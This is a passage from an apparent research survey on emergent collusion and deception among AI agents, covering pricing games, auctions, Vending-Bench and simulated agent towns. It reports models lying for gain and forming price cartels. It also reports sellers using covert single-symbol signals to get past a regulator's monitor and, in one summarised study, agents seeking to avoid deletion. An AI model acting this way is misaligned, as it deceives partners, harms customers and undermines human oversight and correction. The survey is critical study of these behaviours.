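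Self-interested agents that saw each other's proposals learned to compromise. The table shows the results when agents had only the symbols. Each "prosocial" agent received the sum of both agents' rewards. To test whether the messages meant anything, the researchers trained a separate program to guess each agent's hidden values from the exchange. Without any information, the program was 20% accurate.

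| Agents | Share of the best joint reward, with symbols | Same, without communication | Correct guesses, first agent's values | Correct guesses, second agent's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 75% | 77% | 21% | 25% |
| Prosocial | 99% | 95% | 26% | 81% |

Prosocial agents developed a simple language in which the second agent revealed its values and the first worked out the best division, while self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in sequential social dilemmas.

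Agents could lie in this game, but Cao and colleagues did not measure whether they did, and messages without meaning cannot mislead anyone. In a further experiment, self-interested agents trained in a mixed community still exploited prosocial partners without developing a language, obtaining 97% to 100% of their maximum reward when only the symbol channel was open.

Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk predicts that agents will not communicate at all only when their conflict of interest is large. Cao and colleagues found that self-interested agents did not communicate, and interpreted this as consistent with the theory. But their comparison of purely selfish agents with fully prosocial ones cannot show what happens when the conflict is moderate.

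Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied the conflict of interest between a sender and a receiver in small steps. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point on a circle. Each has its own target point, and the angle between the targets ranges from 0° for identical interests to 180° for opposite ones. Standard learning algorithms produced communication between agents whose interests partly conflicted, but it declined as the angle grew and was negligible from 120°. This matches the general shape of the cheap-talk prediction, although the exact thresholds from Crawford and Sobel's model do not apply to a circle.

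On the circle, a random guess misses the receiver's target by 90° on average. If the two agents' targets are 120° apart and the receiver goes exactly where the sender wants, it misses by 120°, so it should eventually stop listening. Meeting halfway would bring both within 60° of their targets, but the sender cannot commit to reporting honestly once it expects the receiver to compromise.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also used each agent's losses to distinguish communication from manipulation. They classed messages as communication if both agents benefited, and as manipulation if the sender gained while the receiver did worse than it would have without messages. Of the experiments with untrained networks in this section, this one comes closest to measuring deceit, but it measures harm to the receiver rather than whether the receiver acted on a false signal.

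### Language models trained together

Language models start out much more cooperative than these networks. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classic strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and their play was cooperative and forgiving, though they responded to provocation.

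Training can remove this friendliness. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small open models from several families by having each play against itself. Each agent's reward was its own payoff. The method compares a game's reward with the average from other games that began in the same way, and makes the choices from above-average games more likely. Every model ended up greedy in all three games tested.

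One of these games, Trust-and-Split, needs communication. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. After each split, the game reveals both hands and starts another round.

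The two players earn the most together when they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to the one who values them more. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0, an average of 50, and the roles even out over time. Agents trained on their own rewards each asked for all ten coins instead. They got five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

These greedy agents still told the truth about their hands. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner was going to demand every coin whatever they said. The negotiating agents of 2018 fell into meaningless repetition in a similar position, but the language models already had a language and probably kept telling the truth because training gave them no reason to stop.

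Lies appeared when the partner could not learn. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, run at a low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. In some exchanges where it held scissors and its partner held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and told its partner to ask for fewer coins. The larger model accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result.

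This fits the prediction that senders benefit from deceiving receivers that never become more sceptical. Nobody told the model to lie, though it had an incentive to. But the evidence for deceit is a set of example conversations, not a count of false statements, and the model's reward could have risen as much because of greedy demands as because of lies.

Piche and colleagues also tested a training rule that takes account of the other agent's rewards and past play. In six of eight runs, it produced agents that cooperated with each other and retaliated against greed, and a new model trained against them learned to cooperate.

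Two greedy sellers would undercut each other. This seems at first to conflict with the pricing experiments, in which Q-learning sellers kept prices high. The fixed number of rounds is one possible reason, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the number random. The studies also differ in their learning algorithms, their payoffs and what the agents knew at the start. Neither set of experiments can show whether language models trained together in a market would compete or collude.

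### Starting without language

The agents in Gathering, on the commons and in the negotiation game began as randomly initialised neural networks. They had no language and had never processed text about cartels or lying, so they could not have been imitating human writing. If such an agent comes to send false signals, as the evolved robots did with their lights, the cause must lie in the rewards, the environment and the learning process, which makes the behaviour clean evidence of emergence. Such evidence is scarce, however, and *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) adds that earlier studies of deception among reinforcement learners tended to use settings where agents had little influence over each other.

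The same ignorance makes these agents a poor guide to current ones. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents could not bargain, build consensus or reason about each other's thoughts. A language-model agent can do all of this, and it can propose a cartel in its first message without first discovering by chance what a signal might mean. The absence of collusion among simple learners is therefore weak evidence that language models will not collude.

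The small model that misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors is more like the agents now in use, but the source of its lies is harder to identify. It had already learned from human text how people mislead each other, so reinforcement learning may only have made it use an existing tactic more often. Researchers could measure the effect of reinforcement learning by counting the model's false statements before and after that training, both against partners that adapt and against partners that don't.

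## Experiments with language-model agents in markets and small games

Most experiments that test whether language-model agents will collude use small markets. The experiments differ in how hard the researchers pushed the agents to collude, how many agents took part and whether the agents could exchange messages. These differences determine how much each result can predict.

### Two sellers without a channel

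In the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, two sellers told to pursue long-run profit competed in the market from the founding Q-learning experiment, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The researchers tested two prompts, running each 21 times. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, GPT-4 charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. With the prompt that only repeated the goal of long-run profit, it charged more, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price, and total profit came close to a monopolist's. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 with this second prompt in February 2026, so the effect persisted after two years of progress.

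The line about undercutting gave the sellers no new information, since sellers with the other prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more. The two prompts differed in emphasis, and the effects of emphasis are hard to predict. For example, Fish and colleagues wrote a third prompt by adding to the undercutting prompt a statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly moved (1.685 compared with 1.689), although in theory impatience weakens a cartel. The sellers' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

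To test whether worry about price wars affects prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early period and replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the seller's next price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased the seller's other notes each time, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The written plans therefore affect prices, though only slightly.

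The evidence of retaliation is weaker. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a seller charged about 0.01 less after its rival had charged 0.10 less. Sellers also tended to stay near their own previous prices, so a lasting cut of 0.10 would eventually lead the rival to lower its price by about 0.02. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 would still earn about 6% more after the rival's full response. Retaliation of this average size is too mild to deter undercutting, although the sellers might react more strongly to a large cut. They may have kept prices high mainly because they wrongly expected undercutting to start a price war.

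If so, a seller more willing to experiment should earn more. In mixed pairs, the seller with the undercutting prompt did earn more than its rival while charging less, although both still priced above the competitive level.

### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* with two incentivised firms that could not message each other. For 50 rounds, each firm chose how much of two goods to produce, without knowing when the game would end. This is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. The price of each good was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the firms' combined output of that good. In the main setting, one firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

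If the firms compete in both markets, the one-shot equilibrium price is 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each makes only the good it can make more cheaply and charges the monopoly price of 70, each earns 1,800. This cuts consumer surplus by a third, where consumer surplus is the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay. In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each firm ended up as the only seller of one good, and consumer surplus was 73% of its equilibrium level.

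Firms never re-entered a market they had left. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation, which is plausible. A firm that re-entered against a rival producing the monopoly quantity would gain 200 for one round. If re-entry set off permanent competition, the firm would lose 356 in every later round, so staying out is worthwhile for any firm with a discount factor above 0.36. But the agents may also have stopped considering a good once they no longer made it. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by forcing one firm to re-enter and observing how its rival responded, as Calvano and colleagues did with price cuts.

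Firms can also divide the markets without harming customers. Each firm can make one of the goods at a lower cost, so they would specialise somewhat even under competition, with the lower-cost firm making 64% of each good. Lin and colleagues tested six models and found that many could divide the markets, but only a few also restricted output at customers' expense. The cost differences are not the whole explanation, however, since GPT-4.1 still reached a collusive outcome when the costs differed by only 1.

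### What a message channel adds

Repeated-game theory suggests that messages should help sellers settle on one of many possible prices. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* by running auctions with and without a channel for messages between sellers. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. All ten agents ran on GPT-4.1 and had instructions to maximise profit, and each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds.

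In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, and in ten others sellers could not send messages. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude, but Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the ability to send them as a hint. The sessions with messages therefore fall somewhere between those where collusion is incentivised and those where it is offered.

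The average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could send messages and $87.71 when they could not, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Their behaviour differed more clearly. Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and a language model that graded their private reasoning found significantly more coordination in it.

Yet these sellers earned less, averaging $451 in total profit compared with $613. That difference is also uncertain, but the figures imply that they made only about half as many trades. The buyers were also language models and could refuse to pay, unlike the customers in the pricing experiments, who were represented by a demand formula. If a cartel asks such buyers for too much, it can lose more from missed sales than it gains from higher prices.

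With five identical sellers who value the good at $80 and five identical buyers who value it at $100, supply equals demand at any price in that range. Agrawal and colleagues call prices above the $90 midpoint supracompetitive. A price of $95 does give sellers more of the gains from trade than buyers, but sellers could get that price without colluding.

Anthropic ran its pricing game with three to eight incentivised sellers that all paid the same wholesale price. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niche each seller would serve. Sellers without the channel still matched prices to the penny.

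Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion but does not report how many runs it made, how often sellers colluded or how high prices went. The missing price level matters most for the sellers without a channel, because fierce competition between sellers of the same product would also lead to identical prices. Prices that match to the penny are evidence of collusion only if they are well above cost.

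Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count collusive runs of a pricing experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three incentivised sellers of the same product, which cost each of them 10 a unit, set prices for ten rounds, and the cheapest made the sale. Sellers could broadcast a message to each other every round, although the paper's summary of findings describes collusion "without explicit coordination channels". A run counted as collusive if prices trended upwards or stayed at 15 or more.

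Sellers with a communication channel colluded in one of five runs with the basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised them to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona. Even if the persona made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The runs show that sellers with a channel sometimes collude, but there are too few runs to establish which wording matters.

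A communication channel clearly changes how sellers collude, since they can propose a price in the first round instead of finding one by trial and error. The evidence that it makes cartels more profitable is much weaker, partly because nothing in these experiments forces sellers to stick to their agreements.

### Prompts that software has tuned for profit

Fish and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, but firms could use software to search for more profitable ones. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian had two GPT-5.2 sellers that could not message each other compete in four markets for 30 periods each. A language model then used the records to revise the instructions that both sellers shared. Tian repeated this three times.

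The sellers already charged prices above the competitive level before any revision to their instructions. Afterwards, their prices were steadier and they shared the profit more evenly. Total profit did not change significantly, but each seller's profit moved significantly closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The same pattern appeared in four new markets with different demand, so the instructions did more than list good prices for the training markets.

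None of the published instructions mentions a cartel. They advise sellers to keep a steady gap between their price and the rival's, avoid ties, and back away from prices at which sales suddenly drop. The final version also states that profit often comes from pricing clearly below the leading seller. If both sellers acted on that, they would start a price war. A reader would have trouble telling from the instructions alone whether they supported collusion.

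This set-up pushed harder towards collusion than an ordinary incentive does, because the optimiser's goal was the sellers' combined profit and it wrote one set of instructions for both, much as a single owner of both firms would. The result is most relevant to rivals that buy the same tuned prompt from one supplier. Two firms that each tuned a prompt for their own profit might undercut each other.

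### High prices among poor traders

All these studies compare prices with a competitive benchmark and assume that agents would reach it if they did not collude. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a double auction with 11 buyers, 11 sellers and no message channel. Each incentivised agent had a private limit between $0.75 and $3.25, which was the most a buyer should pay or the least a seller should accept. Competition should lead to six trades per round at about $2.00. The researchers ran each of three models ten times and compared the results with figures for human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. The table shows the fifth and last round.

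| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Humans (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not reported |

The human traders' prices moved steadily closer to $2.00 over the five rounds. Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 mini had prices that followed a similar path, and they did not get as close.

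Most agents improved their offers by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 usually waited to trade until almost no gap remained between the best bid and the best ask, so rounds often ended before profitable trades could happen. The first offer also strongly influenced the other side. For example, when sellers opened, GPT-5.4 buyers nearly always began by offering the most they could afford, which gave away their whole profit.

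Struski and colleagues therefore warn against taking high prices as proof of collusion. They also point out that repeated one-cent cuts were common among agents that were only haggling, although Agrawal and colleagues had interpreted these cuts as a possible signal between sellers. Poor trading can push prices up or down. In the last round, GPT-5.4's average price was below $2.00, whereas a sellers' cartel would aim for high prices.

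This objection is strong when the only evidence is a price above the benchmark, but weaker against comparisons within an experiment. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the same model charged more after a change to its prompt or to a single sentence in its plans, which poor trading skill alone does not explain.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs a longer and less tidy test called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. The prompt tells them to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance.

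Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 and two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also engaged in deception and sought power over others to win. Andon Labs found no such deception by the next model, Opus 4.8. It still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had, and it did worse on the benchmark.

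The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

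These comparisons show that the behaviour varies between models but not why. Each release differs from the last in both training and ability, so Opus 4.8 may have lied less because its training made it more honest or because it pursued profit less effectively. To find out, a developer would need to train two versions of the same model that differ only in the part of the training suspected of causing the difference.

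In July 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete in a vending-machine simulation. The models knew that their rivals were AIs, but pseudonyms hid which model was which. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) counts 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke, far more than the others, and credits this cheating with a record profit of $11,182. But according to TechFeed, that figure was Opus 5's average when it ran the business alone. When the models competed, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

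Here deception worked against collusion. A seller that agrees to a minimum price and then undercuts it deceives its rivals, but its customers pay less. Counting agreements alone will overstate the harm to customers, so researchers also need to record the prices sellers actually charged.

### Warnings, penalties and changes to the rules

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether oversight could prevent collusion. They told sellers that a regulator was monitoring their messages and that colluders would lose their licences. A separate language model rated the messages for collusion and, after the first top rating, limited all sellers to five characters per message. The average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow that could be read as a call for lower prices.

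Oversight made no visible difference once the sellers also received a message from their chief executive, who threatened to decommission those with poor profit margins. The average price was then $96.16 with oversight and $96.26 without it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers gave more weight to pressure from their superior than to the risk of punishment. However, the message also said that management tracked the average price of each seller's completed trades, which gave sellers a reason to hold out for high prices even if they made fewer sales. Their total profit was no higher than before, so they may have been following a new goal of keeping their average price high.

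This oversight combined a warning with a real penalty, so the experiment cannot show which lowered prices. Huang and colleagues report that warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced them.

Another of their experiments changed the rules instead. Three agents competed for 20 hours of cheap computing time, enough for only two of them to finish a two-stage job. An agent that had completed a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent did this after its first stage, always for the third agent. When the option was free, the first and third agents tended to take all the cheap hours and leave the second unable to finish. When it cost $80, their alliance was only temporary, and fewer trials ended this way. Six trials is a small sample, but a fee has the advantage that it can work even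 on an agent that sees nothing wrong with the alliance.

### Offers of an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz offered a secret tool to agents playing one of two games in groups of four. In Liar's Bar, the bluffing game mentioned earlier, a player lays cards face down and claims they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river.

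The researchers also offered secret strategic hints on the same terms as the secret message channel. In the standard offer, they described the tool as unfair. The chosen partner also had to agree, and there was no penalty for refusing.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer did not mention unfairness, however, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models in the main test fell to 16% or less, but several small models still accepted more than half the time.

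GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but only 3% of its offers led to an alliance, because it almost always chose Claude as its partner and Claude declined.

Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small open models to study what happened after the tools became active. In Liar's Bar, allies with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. About three quarters of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other, a use of the channel that the agents worked out themselves. Allies given the hints, by contrast, were told not to challenge each other, so those that followed the hints were colluding on instruction.

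These acceptance rates are weaker evidence of emergent collusion than a cartel among incentivised agents would be. An incentivised agent has to think of colluding, find a method and a willing partner, and decide that the plan is worthwhile. Zeng and Rudzicz supplied the idea and the method, so their agents only had to agree and name a partner.

In the standard version, the offer of the channel came from the game's designer, which may have suggested that accepting was allowed. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52%, and a smaller Qwen model's fell from 100% to zero.

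Compliance does not fully explain these results, however. Under neutral wording, the two models that refused the openly unfair offer accepted the secret tools 49% to 100% of the time, but harmless tools at most 37% of the time.

The table compares the studies on these points.

| Study | Degree of prompting | Agents | Message channel | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Incentivised | 2 sellers | No | High prices that depend on wording |
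| Lin and colleagues | Incentivised | 2 firms | No | Many models divide markets, few harm customers |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Incentivised; the channel may act as a hint | 5 sellers, 5 buyers | With and without | More coordination with messages, but no clear gain in profit |
| Anthropic | Incentivised | 3–8 sellers | With and without | Agreed minimum prices with a channel, matched prices without |
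| Huang and colleagues | Incentivised; some prompts urge patience | 3 sellers | Yes | Collusion in 4 of 15 runs |
| Tian | Incentivised, with a prompt tuned for joint profit | 2 sellers | No | Steadier prices, similar total profit |
| Struski and colleagues | Incentivised | 11 sellers, 11 buyers | No | Less efficient trading than humans, without clear collusion |
| Vending-Bench Arena, July 2026 | Strongly incentivised | 3 sellers | Yes | Price agreements that sellers broke |
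| Zeng and Rudzicz | Offered | 4 players | Offered in secret | 10 of 12 models accept at least 98% of the time |

A 98% acceptance rate is therefore more relevant to a deployed population in which somebody advertises a tool for collusion than as a forecast that 98% of agents will collude. As Zeng and Rudzicz note, that person would have no reason to call the tool unfair, so the rates under neutral wording are the better guide. Under that wording, even the models that had refused often accepted.

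## Long-running societies and swarms of language-model agents

In the experiments so far, an agent chose a price, a quantity or an answer to an offer, and researchers could calculate what each choice earned. Agents at work have far more options. An agent that maintains software may write files, message other agents and search the web for days without anyone calculating its profit. Since 2023, researchers have built simulations that resemble this work more closely than pricing games do.

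Agents in these simulations can combine many tools, so they may do things the designers never planned. They keep memories, which let them carry debts, grudges and plans from one day to the next, and some run for weeks. The simulations often have no single payoff. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports that each agent in the virtual towns described below had goals linked to its role, but that the environment as a whole had none. Researchers therefore have no equilibrium to compare the outcome with and must decide for themselves what counts as misconduct. Long runs are also expensive, so researchers seldom do many of them.

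The forerunners were Smallville and Project Sid. In Smallville, a 2023 simulation by Stanford and Google researchers, 25 agents socialised in a small town. For Project Sid, the start-up Altera put more than a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft in 2024. According to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026), the Minecraft agents took up different occupations and developed markets and the beginnings of a religion.

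### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a virtual town for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for actions ranging from writing a diary to setting fire to a building. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents could propose new laws at the town hall, which passed with 70% of the vote.

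The agents' energy fell constantly, and they died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more in a regular contest, where they presented their achievements and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also ask each other for credits or steal them.

The table shows how the towns ended up. Violations are acts of violence, theft or arson. The violation totals for the four single-model towns come from Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026). The last column counts messages in which an agent falsely claimed to be out of credits or energy.

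| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Violations | Confirmed false pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 7 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents discussed plans for cooperation but did not earn the credits they needed, and they died within a week. The Claude agents passed many laws, and 98% of their 332 votes were in favour.

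The reported counts are inconsistent. For the mixed town, Huxiu gives 352 violations, while the agent-by-agent counts in the paper add up to 237. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to one agent, Flora, in a table but 56 in its account of Flora's campaign.

The prompts presented violence and theft as options to every agent and encouraged some agents to use them. They told every agent that it could gain influence by asserting "social dominance" through physical interactions such as punching, but also that physical violence was criminal. They mentioned theft as a possibility while calling it illegal and risky. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations among the suggested methods, and the intelligence specialist had instructions to take what it could.

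Since every town used the same prompts, the difference between no violations and 683 must come largely from the models. But that count is a poor guide to how Gemini agents would behave in an office if nobody had suggested violence to them.

### False pleas for credits

Agents had much less encouragement to lie about money. The published prompts never suggested it, although agents needed credits to survive. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, but the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The prompt displayed an agent's balance at the start of every turn, so these false claims were probably not mistakes. One Grok agent announced that it was dying while it held about 15 credits, which it never used to recharge.

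Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts. However, the prompts, tool descriptions and founding constitution they published expressly ban violence, theft and arson, but not lying. The Claude agents may have obeyed the rules they were given without being honest more generally. A developer who checked only for prohibited actions would have rated their town the safest of the five.

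The number of flagged messages does not show that Claude was the most deceptive model. One plea sent to five agents counts as five lies, and all 29 messages flagged as deceptive in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also ran for 15 days, while the Grok agents made four false pleas in roughly four days, nearly the same daily rate.

Eleven of the 29 flagged messages were part of two experiments, not pleas for credits. In these experiments, agents agreed to publish claims they knew to be false and watch how the others reacted. The researchers left these messages out of the total because the town's laws rewarded agents for testing claims, and an approved experiment is debatable as a violation. Still, this was the most organised deception in the study, and the agents had devised it themselves.

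These figures are more reliable than most counts of lies by language models because the researchers checked each suspected deception against the ledger, the voting records and the action log. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had picked out the suspected cases by classifying all 70,489 logged actions. The researchers could confirm only 12 of the 28 cases in the mixed town and 5 of the 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the supposed lies were accurate complaints about thefts and fires. The classifier probably also missed subtler deception, such as leaving out an important fact, so the confirmed cases are a minimum.

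Few of the attempts at corruption in the same records led to a confirmed deal. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of the trades, the recipient later returned the credits and publicly rejected the deal. As with the broken price agreements in the vending-machine simulation, counting proposals would greatly overstate the amount of collusion.

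### One town, four models

Akkil and colleagues draw their most ambitious conclusion from the mixed town. They argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, so a model that is safe by itself may not be safe in a mixed population. The table shows the share of all actions that were violations.

| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
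| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The rise in rule-breaking for Claude comes from three acts by one agent, Kade. After Flora, which ran on Gemini, had twice burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade's messages make clear that this was retaliation, so the neighbours did affect its behaviour in this case. The measured change is very small, however. Kade broke the rules 3 times in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and never in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. Even at the mixed town's rate, it would have had about a one in four chance of breaking no rules in 1,826 actions.

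The drop for Grok is much larger, from 4.6% to 0.4%, and the researchers attribute it to a more peaceful majority restraining Grok. But Grok also played different roles in the two towns. In the all-Grok town, the fighting began among the conflict mediator, the resource strategist and the intelligence specialist. In the mixed town, Grok played the intelligence specialist, a scientist and a tool designer, while Gemini played the mediator and the strategist. Some of the drop could therefore have come from giving Grok gentler roles.

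Roles cannot explain all the differences in rule-breaking. The conflict mediator in the mixed town committed three violations, while Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 between them. The risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town. To isolate the effect of the neighbours, the researchers would need to compare each character, running on the same model, in both kinds of town. They could also repeat the mixed town with the models assigned to different roles.

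The researchers ran each of the five set-ups several times and say the general course of events was consistent, but the published figures come from one representative run of each. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank models. They also used fast, cheap versions of the models and the same ten characters throughout. Verdict reports that Emergence AI, which ran the study, builds autonomous agents and systems for coordinating them, and supplies both to businesses. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need to control whole systems of agents as well as individual models.

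Emergence AI had a second round under way by early July 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类* describes the results, summarising a Bloomberg report. Emergence World 2 ran seven identical environments with different AI systems for 16 days, and the researchers added shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. They found that agents gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers struggled to understand, and tried to hide what they were doing. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

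The vote illustrates what can happen when receivers are too trusting. It is weaker evidence of how often agents deceive each other unprompted, because the company designed the scenario to test how they respond to trouble. The private language is also ambiguous, since agents that abbreviate messages to save effort could become hard to follow without intending to conceal anything. The summary gives no counts that would help distinguish abbreviation from concealment.

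### Scarcity, with and without a shared goal

The towns combined scarcity with politics, crime and assigned personalities, which makes the effect of scarcity hard to isolate. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, studied scarcity in a much simpler setting. Five agents running on small open models used energy for every token they generated, and larger models used more per token. Correct answers to exam questions earned them 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. If several agents answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working until another agent donated some.

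The researchers changed one line of the prompt to give some agents the goal of maximising their own energy and others the goal of maximising the group's total energy. They ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds per run.

In the standard setting, agents with the individual goal never donated. With the group goal, one of the small agents spent 29% of its actions on donations, and three others donated less often. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which consumed more than they earned. The donations kept both active longer, one for an average of 19 rounds instead of 14 and the other for 10 instead of 5.

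This left the donors much worse off. Two of the three small agents, which had never run out of energy under the individual goal, now did so in some runs. Every agent spent more energy than it earned, whereas all three small agents had previously earned more than they spent. The agents cooperated readily when the prompt asked them to serve the group, but they were poor at judging whether their help was worth the energy they gave up.

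When the researchers halved the number of questions, agents with the individual goal still never donated, and the three small ones remained active throughout. When the researchers instead removed the extra energy charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, even with the group goal. Donations therefore depended on both a shared goal and an agent that needed rescuing. Because the donations followed from the instructions, they are not evidence that scarcity makes self-interested agents cooperate.

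Hansen and colleagues also tested whether scarcity led to harm. An agent could use 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one agent ever did this, four times in all, and only when pursuing its own energy. But sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so the other agents may have avoided it because they had more to gain by using their turns to earn.

Talk was an easier way to gain an advantage. Before each round, agents recommended actions to one another. Those with the individual goal more often advised several rivals to attempt the same question, which would force the rivals to share a reward, while planning to do something else themselves. They sometimes asked for donations too. This resembles cheap talk in game theory, but bad advice is not necessarily deceptive, since a small model may give it by mistake. The researchers did not test whether the senders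 expected their rivals to lose.

Because each setting had five runs and the models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, the large contrasts matter more than the exact figures. The difference between no donations and dozens is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Cheating in a research swarm

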